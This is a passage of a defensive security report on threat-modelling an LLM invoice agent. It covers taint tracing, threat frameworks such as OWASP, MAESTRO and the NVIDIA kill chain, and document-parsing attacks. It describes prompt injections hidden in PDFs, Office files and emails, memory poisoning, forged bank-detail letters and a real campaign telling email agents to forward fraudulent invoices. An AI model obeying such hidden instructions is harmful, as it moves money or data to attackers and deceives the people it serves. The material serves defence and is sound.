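The levels measure how predictable a system is, not how dangerous it is. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools. A level 1 system with a sensitive tool may be fairly safe if nothing untrusted can reach that tool. A level 3 system may also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and someone validates its output.

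For a single invoice, the example workflow is at level 2. The steps always come in the same order, and the model's recommendation decides only whether the invoice goes forward or stops. A team could list every route in an afternoon. Across invoices, the workflow no longer fits level 2, because the notes form a loop from the agent to the database and back, and NVIDIA's account of levels 1 and 2 relies on there being no loops. The company can make the workflow traceable again by keeping the notes out of retrieval. If it needs them there, it has to treat the database as a source that every past supplier can write to.

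Suppose instead that the company let the agent choose freely among four tools: searching email, querying the database, opening a supplier's website and making a payment. Six steps would allow 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, and the agent might take more than six steps. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at level 3 "almost intractable" in the general case. It still recommends taint tracing for these systems while the agent is running, when the software has to follow only the path the agent actually takes.

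When mapping level 3, the safe assumption is that an attacker can reach every tool once the agent has read anything untrusted. The resulting map connects every source to every sink, so it is quick to draw but not very informative. It does show the risk of letting the agent choose its own steps. Invoices arrive in much the same form each time, so there is little reason to let the agent invent a new procedure for each one.

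This partly answers AmChamSG's question to CSA about how companies could identify tainted flows without building resource-intensive new systems. A drawing and two tables are enough to start with if the workflow is fixed, but resource-intensive systems become hard to avoid when the agent chooses its own steps.

### Onboarder and ScamSeer

CSA's addendum, published in June 2026 after a public consultation, works through example systems with different degrees of autonomy. One of them, Onboarder, helps an organisation take on new clients. It fetches documents, looks up related material through RAG and gives a report to a human evaluator.

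A trace naturally starts with the fetched documents, since strangers may have written them. Their taint passes into the model's input and then into the report, so under the taint rule the whole report is untrusted, including any sentence where the model restates the organisation's own policy.

The client's own documents are easier to miss because they are the subject of the work, and someone who has proved their identity can seem trustworthy. But the client wants to be accepted, describes their own business and source of money, and chooses which papers to send. A passport check may confirm a name and date of birth, but it doesn't confirm what the covering letter says. A trace that marked web pages but not the application file would miss the one outsider certain to have both a motive and an opportunity.

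Two more arrows would affect the result. If Onboarder's reports on past clients are added to the store it searches, one applicant's claims can reach the assessment of another, through the same loop as in the invoice workflow. If the evaluator can open the original documents, some evidence reaches the decision without passing through the model. Otherwise, the evaluator sees only the report, and every route from the client to the decision runs through a component that the client may have influenced.

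ScamSeer, the addendum's fraud detection example, makes allow-or-deny decisions automatically. The decision is the sink because no evaluator reviews it before it takes effect.

Suppose the agent screens bank transfers for fraud. A fraudster writes the payment reference and may have chosen the account name, and the agent has to read both to do its job. Designers therefore can't keep untrusted data away from the model, as they might with a payment tool. The inventory can still separate what the fraudster writes from what the bank records, such as the age of an account or the number of earlier transfers. Even those records need some care, because a fraudster can make small, ordinary payments for months to build up a respectable history.

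ScamSeer can also do harm either by allowing a scam or by denying an honest payment. Someone might want it to deny a competitor's payments, and if it reads customers' fraud reports, a handful of false ones could make it do so. A trace of only the inputs that could lead to "allow" would miss the form on which customers file those reports.

### When everything ends up marked

Applied strictly, the taint rule marks every payment record in the invoice workflow, because every invoice comes from an outsider. A map with the same warning everywhere doesn't help readers decide where to look first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares published designs, finds that this over-tainting is common in systems that pass labels through every operation. Such systems are sound, meaning that no tainted influence goes unmarked, but they also mark data that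 tainted input did not affect. *Flowsh* is explicit about this tradeoff and gives a command's output the label of every input, including those that had no effect on it.

Some researchers have tried to mark less content as tainted. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced the model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone so that it inherits only their labels. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, selective marking of this kind matches the strict result in at least 85% of cases and considerably shrinks the over-tainted set, but gives up some soundness. That loss may be acceptable for an assistant that would otherwise refuse much of its work, but it is harder to accept in a threat model because an attacker will look for cases where the method misses an influence.

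Other remedies for a drawing take less work. The company can label fields instead of whole documents, so that a confirmed account number gets a different label from an unconfirmed amount. It can record the set of writers behind each item, which still differs between invoices when every label reads "untrusted". It can also change the workflow so that trusted and untrusted content mix less often. For example, the contract rate stays trusted if code looks it up in a table without going through a model that has just read the invoice.

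Over-tainting also matters less if the team works backwards from each sink and lists the fields that arrive with no outside check. The company can act on that list, whereas learning that a payment record is tainted is no surprise. For automatic payments, the list currently contains the account number and the recommendation. The account number problem is straightforward to fix, and the unchecked recommendation may be a reason to lower the limit.

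### Software that the buyer cannot see into

Many companies will buy an invoice agent as a hosted service instead of building one. The buyer then sees a place to upload documents, a results screen and perhaps a connection to the payment system. The parser, the database and any memory belong to the vendor.

The taint rule still applies when the buyer can't see inside a vendor's product. The buyer draws the product as one shape, lists its inputs, and gives every output the label of the least trusted input. This overstates the taint, but it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. To shrink the marked area, the buyer can then ask which connectors are active, what the service stores between documents, whether it retrieves its own earlier output, and who writes the tool descriptions that the model reads.

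Some of the answers will be vague. When nobody has described how a tool behaves, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues marks its data as "unknown", lets the data through, and requires an answer only when the data reaches a check that depends on it. If there is still no answer, the check fails. A buyer can do the same on paper by writing "unknown" beside the vendor's memory and treating it as untrusted wherever it leads to a payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that such defaults may silently block safe work.

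The buyer can also test the service from outside, for example by putting a harmless, made-up product name into a test invoice and checking whether it appears in the results for other suppliers. If it does, the service is carrying text from one case to another, and the map needs an arrow showing that. If it doesn't, the buyer has learned much less, because the invoice can still influence the model's output without the name appearing. Wen's method for finding such influence uses logs of what the agent read and did, so a buyer who wants to use anything like it needs those logs from the vendor.

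## Using threat lists to write out attack paths

A map shows where a supplier's text can go, but the team still has to work out how a dishonest supplier could misuse that text. Published threat lists help because they include attacks that a team new to AI agents might not think of. The entries are general, so the team has to turn each relevant one into an attack path that traces every stage from entry point to harmful effect.

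### Lists of threat types

Microsoft developed STRIDE for ordinary software. It covers six classes of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that one shouldn't have). The team goes through its data-flow diagram and asks whether each class could occur at each element. The invoice workflow has nine elements if the team counts the supplier, mail server, parser, two models, database, approval rule, clerk and payment system. That makes 54 questions, not counting any about the arrows, though many have quick answers.

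Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it doesn't cover data poisoning, agents' unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. The point about poisoning is debatable, because a team could classify a forged letter from Marlow Print as spoofing. But if the real Marlow sends a false letter, nobody has impersonated anyone or altered a stored record, and the company's software has filed the letter as designed. An experienced analyst would probably still notice the problem, but a beginner relying only on STRIDE's six classes might not.

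OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17, including memory poisoning and tool misuse. Readers find the relevant threats by answering questions about their own system, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The invoice agent mostly doesn't decide its own steps, but it does rely on stored memory. OWASP omits general retrieval threats from this taxonomy because another of its lists covers them, so the 17 threats alone give a company little help with stored supplier letters.

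That other list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP updated in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings are ninth.

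In December 2025, OWASP also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts and coded ASI01 to ASI10 (OWASP, 2025). *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) describes ASI01, agent goal hijack, as redirecting an agent's objectives or decisions through untrusted content such as documents, emails and retrieved text. PointGuard AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and the exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09), among other entries. All three apply to the invoice workflow. An altered account number in an invoice is harder to match to an entry, because the agent keeps its proper goal and uses the payment system as intended.

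OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide from November, covers how to address these threats through secure design, access controls, runtime protection and testing.

### Layers and stages

Huang's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team asks what could go wrong in each layer and between layers. This draws attention to parts that a diagram of one invoice's route can leave out, such as the monitoring system, where false data could hide an attack.

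MAESTRO's drawback is its length. Huang lists 13 threats for the agent ecosystem layer alone, and several concern agent marketplaces and registries, which the invoice company doesn't use. The clerk has no separate layer and would probably be included in this one. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO's additions for agents, but warns that methodologies can deter newcomers.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the aims they pursue at different points in an attack. Ward and Harguess used it to diagram a poisoning attack on a RAG system. An outsider needs five preparatory steps, including reconnaissance and finding out how the system works, before placing a poisoned document, but a malicious employee can skip them all. In the invoice company, anyone who can edit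 the payment policy could therefore attack much faster than a supplier, even though the map labels the policy as trusted. Because ATLAS catalogues attacks, it is less useful for identifying harm that involves no attacker, such as errors caused by a policy that finance staff forgot to update.

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages. The attacker studies the system (recon), places content where the model will read it (poison), takes control of the model's output (hijack), makes that influence last (persist) and causes harm (impact). A loop called "iterate/pivot" covers attackers who use a hijacked agent to reach other data or change the agent's goals. At each stage, defenders ask how they could stop the attack.

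The kill chain works better for attacks that inject instructions than for attacks that supply false facts. NVIDIA counts deliberately false output as a hijack, but an agent that copies a criminal's account number from an invoice is accurately repeating false input, so a team looking for the moment when the attacker takes control would not find one.

### OWASP's expense agent

The closest published match to the invoice workflow is OWASP's threat model of an agent that handles employees' expense claims. The agent extracts information from each claim, processes the attached documents and routes the claim through the finance workflow. OWASP identifies nine threats from its taxonomy that apply to this agent. The last column shows how they apply to the invoice workflow.

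| Threat | OWASP's example | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning (T1) | An attacker submits slightly varied false claims until the agent treats them as normal | A supplier raises its charges a little each month, and notes on earlier payments make each rise look normal |
| Tool misuse (T2) | A crafted invoice makes the agent email customer records to an attacker | The agent has no email tool, but an attacker could misuse the payment system or the database write |
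| Privilege compromise (T3) | A request makes the agent switch to an administrator's role | Possible if the agent's login carries more rights than it needs |
| Goal manipulation (T6) | Injected instructions make the agent value speed above verification | The same attack works on automatic payments up to $5,000 |
| Misaligned behaviour (T7) | An attacker exploits processing-time targets to get fraudulent transactions past checks | Possible if the system prompt stresses paying on time |
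| Untraceability (T8) | Injected instructions make a logging agent delete evidence of fraud | The agent writes the notes, so they can't serve as independent evidence |
| Reviewer overload (T10) | Thousands of minor requests lead reviewers to wave through large frauds | A flood of invoices above $5,000 could do this to the clerk |
| Poisoned communication between agents (T12) | False messages lead to fake reconciliation reports | Doesn't apply with one agent |
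| Rogue agents (T13) | A compromised HR agent grants false salary increases | Doesn't apply with one agent |

Seven of the nine carry over in some form, which makes the model a good source of ideas. But the examples are short, and most go straight from the attacker's input to the damage. In the tool misuse example, a crafted invoice leads the agent to email out customer records. OWASP explains that the email isn't checked because the agent treats its email tool as trusted, but a company would still have to work out where the agent got the records.

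Most of the examples also involve tricking or taking over an agent. The examples leave out the obvious way to cheat on expenses, which is to submit a single convincing false receipt. OWASP comes closer to the Marlow case in its model of an office copilot, an assistant connected to an employee's email and files. In that model, an injected instruction makes the copilot replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the employee makes the transfer.

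OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to systems with several agents. *Case Studies*, a summary of the guide's examples, adds threats that a MAESTRO analysis found in a single expense agent with RAG and human review. These threats are plausible scenarios rather than reports of real incidents.

In one example, a company updates its expense policy but doesn't re-index the vector database, so the agent keeps applying the old rules. The invoice company would have this problem if finance staff lowered a spending limit and the old paragraph stayed in the database. In another example, a claimant describes an expense to resemble an approved category, and the database returns the more permissive parts of the policy. A supplier could try the same with the description on an invoice.

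The expense agent can also skip validation, because its software lets it go straight from gathering data to approval. The invoice workflow is less exposed to this as long as ordinary code fixes the order of its steps.

Finally, the agent may approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. This is unfair to honest claimants, and it lets dishonest ones try again after a rejection. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly approves a doubtful invoice one time in ten. If the supplier submits it ten times and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A duplicate check would stop exact copies, but not copies with a new invoice number.

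*Case Studies* rates a combination of failures as its most dangerous finding. The model invents a rule, the database returns text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. Writing out whole attack paths is useful because a team that examined the model, the database and the approval separately could miss this combination.

### Two methods applied to the database write

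The differences between methods are easier to see on a single element, such as the step that writes the agent's notes to the vector database. A team using STRIDE might find these threats:

| Class | Threat to the database write |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program uses the agent's login to add notes |
| Tampering | An employee with database access changes a stored note |
| Repudiation | Nobody can show which invoice and which chunks led to a note |
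| Information disclosure | A note reveals one supplier's prices to people who shouldn't see them |
| Denial of service | Thousands of similar notes crowd useful text out of the five retrieved chunks |
| Elevation of privilege | A supplier's claim gains the standing of a company record |

With the AI kill chain, the team would follow one attack over time:

1. Recon: a supplier learns that the agent consults notes on past decisions.
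2. Poison: it sends an invoice that states, falsely, that the company has waived purchase orders for its work.
3. Hijack: the agent accepts the statement and repeats it in its note.
4. Persist: the note stays in the database.
5. Iterate/pivot: later invoices bring up the note, and the agent repeats the claim in new notes.
6. Impact: the company pays for work that nobody ordered.

STRIDE finds more kinds of problem. The stolen login, the missing records and the crowded database don't appear in the kill chain because this attacker doesn't need them. But the kill chain describes the false waiver better. The STRIDE table lists it in one line under elevation of privilege, without showing that the payment may come months later or that deleting the original note would leave the copies in place. NVIDIA treats this loop as irrelevant to its own example, a simple RAG application with a fixed sequence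 of steps. The invoice workflow also has a fixed sequence, but the loop matters there because the workflow's notes feed back into the database.

The kill chain also helps identify where to intervene. To prevent persistence, NVIDIA recommends cleaning data before storing it, tracking where it came from, and requiring human approval or stricter cleaning for writes that affect a shared store. Approving 3,000 notes a month would be a lot of work for a clerk, so the company would probably want to limit what a note can contain.

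Both analyses miss accidental errors in the agent's notes. Suppose the agent misreads Marlow's $59 hourly rate as $95 and records it in a note that later decisions rely on. No attacker is involved, and none of the six STRIDE classes clearly covers this error. OWASP's taxonomy includes cascading hallucinations, in which an agent's false output spreads through its memory and later decisions, so checking that list as well would catch the omission.

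### A sentence for each attack path

A path is easier to check if the team writes it in a standard form:

> [Who] puts [what] into [entry point]. It passes through [stages] and reaches [sink], causing [loss].

An injected instruction gives this path:

> A dishonest supplier adds text to an invoice PDF instructing the model to recommend payment. The instruction passes through the parser, the model and the approval rule to the payment system, causing a loss of up to $5,000 for work that nobody did.

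This attack succeeds only if the parser extracts the instruction, the model follows it and the amount is within the limit. The supplier chooses the amount, so once the parser has extracted the text, only the model's resistance to injection can stop the attack.

A false fact can enter through a letter:

> A criminal posing as Marlow emails a letter with new bank details. The details pass through the parser, vector database, model and approval rule to the payment system, so the company sends $4,200 to the criminal.

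This attack works only if the database returns the letter with Marlow's next invoice and the model uses the letter's account number instead of the one printed on the invoice. The model could do so because the letter says the account has changed. If the criminal is paid, the company still owes Marlow the $4,200, and the agent's note on the payment may make the criminal's account look established. As with an altered invoice, the company can prevent this by checking the account number against one that Marlow confirmed.

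A data leak seems unlikely at first, since the agent can't send messages. NVIDIA's worked example shows how data can get out anyway. An attacker writes a forum post containing hidden instructions, and a company's RAG application adds the post to its vector database. When another user asks about a related topic, the model follows the instructions and encodes internal documents in its answer. The user's browser loads the answer and, in doing so, sends the data to the attacker's server. If the clerk's screen loads web content from the agent's summary, the invoice workflow has the same weakness. Even with a plain-text screen, there is another way out:

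> A rival printing firm submits a $6,000 invoice that describes services much like Marlow's. The attack passes through the parser, the vector database, the model and the clerk, and ends with the company revealing Marlow's prices in an outgoing email.

The database returns a clause from Marlow's contract because the services are similar. The agent's summary gives Marlow's lower rate as a reason to hold the invoice, and the clerk pastes that explanation into a reply to the rival. The rival learns the rate without needing an injection, and the clerk may think they are just being helpful. The earlier map stopped at the clerk's screen, so the team would have to add the clerk's email as a sink.

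### Expert opinion and incident counts

These lists depend heavily on the judgement of the people who compile them. For the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always match. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection ranked first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation was among the most frequent causes of incidents but ranked seventh.

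OWASP says few successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts were overestimating the threat. Recording practices may matter too. If a supplier's false invoice gets past an agent, the company may report it as ordinary fraud without mentioning AI. Expert opinion and incidents match more closely for two other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in a statement published by OWASP, says the match is clearest for excessive agency.

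An incident count can show that a threat is real, but it doesn't show that a list helps people find that threat in their own systems. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same system with known flaws, assigning each team a different method and counting the flaws each team finds. None of the guides described here supports its method with such a test. Huang compares MAESTRO with six older frameworks by what they cover, *Case Studies* presents hypothetical scenarios, and Ward and Harguess estimate the effect of their controls. Claims that one method is more effective than another therefore rest mainly on argument and experience.

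The same code can also refer to different threats in different documents or editions. In version 1.1 of OWASP's taxonomy, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 is supply chain compromise. In *Case Studies*, T16 is the inconsistent treatment of identical claims and T17 is the use of outdated policy. Vector and embedding weaknesses were LLM08 in the 2025 Top 10 and are now ninth, where misinformation used to be. A threat model that records only "T17" or "LLM09" could mislead a reader a year later, so each entry needs the threat's name and the edition of the list.

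### Choosing a list

One threat list for coverage and path tracing for depth are enough for most workflows. Using every list mainly produces duplicates. For example, the forged Marlow letter follows a single attack path but could appear as spoofing in STRIDE, data poisoning in MAESTRO, memory and context poisoning in the agentic Top 10, and the poison stage of the kill chain.

A team that already knows STRIDE can keep using it and look especially for false content that arrives through permitted channels. OWASP's taxonomy is the better choice for a team starting from scratch on the invoice workflow, because it includes the expense model. Tracing paths through the database should fill most of its gaps on retrieval. MAESTRO's extra length is easier to justify for a company that runs several agents on its own infrastructure.

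The team takes each entry in the list and tries to complete the sentence using its map. If it can't, either the threat doesn't apply or the map is missing something, as it was with the clerk's email. The team then works backwards from each sink to find paths the list didn't suggest, and keeps them even if they match no entry. It should also record why it rejected an entry. For example, if it rejected "Rogue agents" because the system has only one agent, whoever connects a second agent will know to reconsider the threat.

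## Threats when documents arrive and are parsed

Most attack paths in the invoice workflow begin with an incoming document. The text that the parser extracts can differ from what a person sees on the page, so the agent that processes Marlow Print's PDF may be working from different text than the clerk who opens the same file.

### Where the two views differ

A document viewer draws the page, so it has to apply the file's rules about fonts, colours, positions and number formats. A parser only collects characters and often skips those rules. An attacker can exploit any rule that one program applies and the other ignores.

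| Source of the difference | What a person sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible styling | Nothing, because the text is tiny, matches the background or lies off the page | The text, looking like any other sentence |
| Invisible Unicode characters (Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number) | Nothing, or an ordinary word | Extra characters that spell out a message or split the word |
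| Writing inside an image | A logo, a stamp or a scan | Whatever the character-recognition software makes of it, including small print and misread digits |
| Metadata and notes | Nothing in the normal view | Titles, comments, image descriptions |
| Layout | Text in a sensible order | The same words in another order |
| Display formats | A scaled or rounded number | The number stored in the file |
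| Text outside the main body | A footer, footnote or text box | Nothing, if the parser skips it |

Missing text is easy to overlook because nothing in the model's answer shows that it is missing. If the footer on Marlow's invoice says the invoice replaces an earlier one, a clerk would know not to pay both, but an agent whose parser drops footers would not.

The weakness is older than today's language models. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack in which people and online services got different content from the same PDF. It also cites work on fonts that draw one character in the shape of another. An invoice using such a font could show Marlow's real account number on the page while the parser extracts a criminal's.

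In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness in RAG systems. They automated 19 ways of secretly altering Word, HTML and PDF files by adding or obscuring content. They ran the files through five popular data loaders, the programs that bring documents into a RAG system, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. These results date from July 2025, and the vendors may have changed their software since.

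### Newer tests on Office files

The closest newer study, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), tested Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and counted wrong answers from finished products. These differences mean it isn't a replication, so comparing the two success rates can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

Li first examined ten widely used parsers and found 31 places in Office files where at least one parser's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of these places a parser picked up invisible content, and in 12 it dropped visible content. Parsers also returned some visible content in altered form. Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell and display it as $1,000, a common way to show figures in thousands, and six of the seven spreadsheet parsers returned the stored number. On a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", some parsers reverse the order of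 the text boxes, which puts the liability on the wrong party.

Li used these differences to build five attacks, none of which contains an instruction. In October 2026, Li tried each attack ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. In 64% of the 400 trials, the system gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy. Because the trials reused the same five files, the rate isn't an estimate of how often a new attack would work.

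Comparing products from the same company is more informative. Anthropic's chat assistant gave the attacker's version in 80% of trials and its coding agent in 24%. The figures for Google's two products were 100% and 22%. The coding agents that did well unpacked the file and inspected its parts, while others relied on standard text extraction.

Li then gave three current models only the extracted text. All three answered 1,000,000 in every trial when asked for the total due on an invoice. One of them checked the total against the line items and found that they agreed, because the parser had left the line items unscaled too. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, since the extracted text doesn't show that the page displays $1,000.

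None of this requires an attacker. In a sample of 2,229 real Office files, Li found number formats that materially changed a displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets, hidden text in 7% of Word documents and footers in 56%. An honest supplier who bills in thousands could confuse the invoice agent.

### Invoice fraud with a message for the agent

Criminals have started to combine hidden text with ordinary invoice fraud. Sublime Security, an email protection company, observed one such campaign on 22 October 2026 and published *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents* four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices of about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The emails typically went to financial controllers and pretended to be from a co-founder or chief executive of their own company. They included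 a fake chain of earlier replies and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

Each message also contained text that mail programs don't display, instructing any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. Trent points out that this routine step alone could put a false invoice into the payment queue. Accounts payable would also receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox and might trust it more as a result.

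Trent does not report any agent obeying the hidden instructions. Sublime tried the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting it. The campaign shows that criminals consider email agents worth targeting, but it is not evidence that the method makes them money.

Hidden text aimed at software was already common in email, but its usual purpose was to evade detection. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told AI security scanners to classify it as harmless. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to obtain a harmless verdict made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing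 in real attacks. The October message asked for an action instead. Another sign of change came that month, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

Such reports don't all use the same terms. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for instructions aimed at an agent and "indirect" for text aimed at a security filter, although both are indirect under the usual definition.

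The October instruction would have failed in the invoice workflow, because that agent has no tool for forwarding email. An $88,000 invoice would also have gone to the clerk. But the clerk reads the agent's summary, and an attacker who knew the workflow could have used the same hidden space to influence it.

### Microsoft's search for invisible characters

The October campaign used Unicode tag characters for its instruction. This little-used set duplicates the English alphabet and usually doesn't appear on screen. Microsoft had been searching customers' email for these characters as a sign of prompt injection, and it described its findings in September 2026.

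The first version of the search matched every message containing a tag character, including legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from tag characters. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches were still harmless. They came from email security products, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages.

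On 8 February 2026 the search produced about 21,000 hits, and the next day it produced more than 1.3 million. The count peaked at 2.37 million in a day. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions for AI systems. The senders were running ordinary phishing that offered business loans, and they had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. Finance-themed domains accounted for roughly 96% of the flagged volume.

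Invisible characters are a good reason to inspect a message, but counting them doesn't measure attacks on agents. Treating every message that contained them as a prompt injection would have given a count of more than a million a day that week. Microsoft's other protections flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters, using signals such as the reputation of the sender and its links. That result is for bulk phishing, and a single forged letter in Marlow's name would have far fewer of those signals.

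### Checking the sender and cleaning the text

A company can put five checks between its mail server and the model. It makes sense to run the faster ones first, so that the slower ones have fewer messages to handle.

The mail server first checks whether the owner of the sending domain authorised the message. Most mail systems can already do this, and the main drawback is that some honest suppliers fail the check because they set up their email badly. A pass shows only that the sender was allowed to use that domain. The loan phishing that Microsoft found went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with an established reputation, from domains that the phishers could replace whenever they liked. The company should also compare the domain with the one it has on file for the supplier. A person has to review messages from new suppliers, which have no domain on file.

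Next, ordinary code removes invisible characters from the email and from the text of its attachments. Microsoft recommends doing this before any keyword filter or AI system receives the text. It takes almost no computing time, and it would have deleted the October instruction, which consisted entirely of tag characters. The code should record what it removes so that the company keeps the evidence of an attempted attack. It also needs exceptions for the three flags and for invisible characters that have proper uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian. This step can't deal with ordinary letters that are too small or too pale to see.

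### Comparing the text with the page

To find tiny or pale text, software can compare what the parser extracted with what the page shows. It can render each page as an image, run character recognition on it and report words that appear in only one version. Using both sources helps because, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian note, a check of the embedded text can miss writing in an image, while a check of the image can miss text hidden in the file. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. The detector found the prompt in all 26 test documents, although its developers had made those documents themselves.

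The comparison has to happen while the original file is still available, because reducing a PDF to plain text removes the evidence that a sentence was white or off the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian measured how this loss affects detection, using generated PDFs that included invoices. A guard model, trained to detect prompt injection, caught about 25% of the injected files when given only their text. A detector that also used the structure of the file caught 971 of 973.

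That detector also raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. Judging by the published figures, nearly all of these were on harmless variants that the researchers had included to make the test harder, so ordinary invoices might cause fewer. But the test files were all synthetic single pages, with no scans, and the detector did badly on some hiding methods it hadn't been trained on. When the instruction was an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

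For Office files, Li's defence usually works out which text is visible and how each number appears from the file's own display rules, without drawing the page. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the layout is ambiguous, it draws the page with two different programs and has a vision model read both images, which takes about 12 seconds. For 3,000 documents a month, the fast method would take 1.5 seconds in total and the slow one ten hours. Either is fast enough for an accounts department, because staff don't wait at the screen for each invoice to clear.

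The staff time spent checking flagged documents costs more. Li's checker flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. At that rate, the company's staff would have to examine 78 flagged documents a month, which would take six and a half hours at five minutes each. A cruder rule that flagged any hidden text would create more work, since 7% of the Word documents in Li's sample contained some.

Very small text is still difficult. Li found that half-point type got past the fast method, and past a version of the slow one that relied on a PDF's text layer instead of its image. Whether someone can see text depends on the screen and the reader, so any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. The comparison also has to tolerate character recognition errors, or it will flag every poor scan. But if it tolerates one wrong digit, it may let through an altered digit in an account number, so those fields need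 an exact match.

The company could instead give the model only an image of the page, which removes most hidden text. Li found that in the document application Notion, the one model that consistently inspected the rendered page resisted all five attacks. Li estimates that using images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. It also doesn't stop visible instructions, which a model can read from an image as well as from text.

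### Fixed fields and quarantine

In the fourth check, the intake software extracts only the fields that the decision needs, such as the supplier's name, invoice number, date, amount and account number. It puts them into a fixed schema, a form that specifies what each field may contain. For example, an amount must be a number, and an account number must have the right length. The approving model receives only this form, so an instruction in an email or at the bottom of a page does not reach it, because the schema has no field for it.

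Ordinary code could fill in the form if every supplier used the same template. Because layouts vary, many companies will use a language model, which has to read the whole document, including any hidden instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents from source files. Injections embedded in the source file succeeded 57% of the time on average, and those meant to break the required output format succeeded 61%. Prompting the model to keep to the format is therefore not enough, and ordinary code has to reject any output that doesn't fit.

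Even strict enforcement controls only the format of an answer, so a false value in the right format can still pass. Falsification was the most successful category of attack in the same study. Free-text fields are another gap. A supplier can write sentences in a field for describing the work, so the company should keep that field short or replace it with a choice from a list.

A fixed form also discards useful information, such as Marlow's note that this invoice replaces an earlier one, unless someone thought to add a field for it. The workflow uses the full text of an invoice to find related chunks in the database, so the company would have to search by supplier name and invoice type instead. That might well be an improvement, because Marlow would have less influence over which parts of the payment policy the agent sees.

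Any document that fails a check goes into quarantine, a holding area that the agent can't read, until a person decides what to do with it. The reviewer needs to see the extracted text beside an image of the page, with the differences marked, because someone who only opens the PDF will see the harmless version, conclude that the software made a mistake and release the file. If the reviewer does release it, the agent should receive only the text visible on the page.

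Quarantine delays documents from honest suppliers, and it depends on a reviewer who may see dozens of false alarms for every real attack and can easily get into the habit of releasing everything. The company can reduce the number of false alarms by correcting recurring causes, for example by asking a supplier to change a template that always fails.

### One invoice that passes every check

In the earlier example, Marlow's $4,200 invoice with the altered account number came from Marlow's own mailbox. The criminal edited the PDF so that the false number appears on the page in the same type as everything else.

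| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The message with Marlow's usual domain | Pass, because it came from Marlow's own mailbox |
| Invisible characters | The text with a list of suspicious characters | Pass, because the number consists of ordinary digits |
| Text against page | The parser's output with the drawn page | Pass, because both contain the false number |
| Fixed schema | Each field with its expected format | Pass, because the criminal's account is a real one |
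| Quarantine | The results of the other checks | Nothing to hold |

Better versions of these checks would give the same result. A parser that made no errors would still extract the false number. Some countries build check digits into account numbers to catch typing errors, but the criminal's number has valid check digits too.

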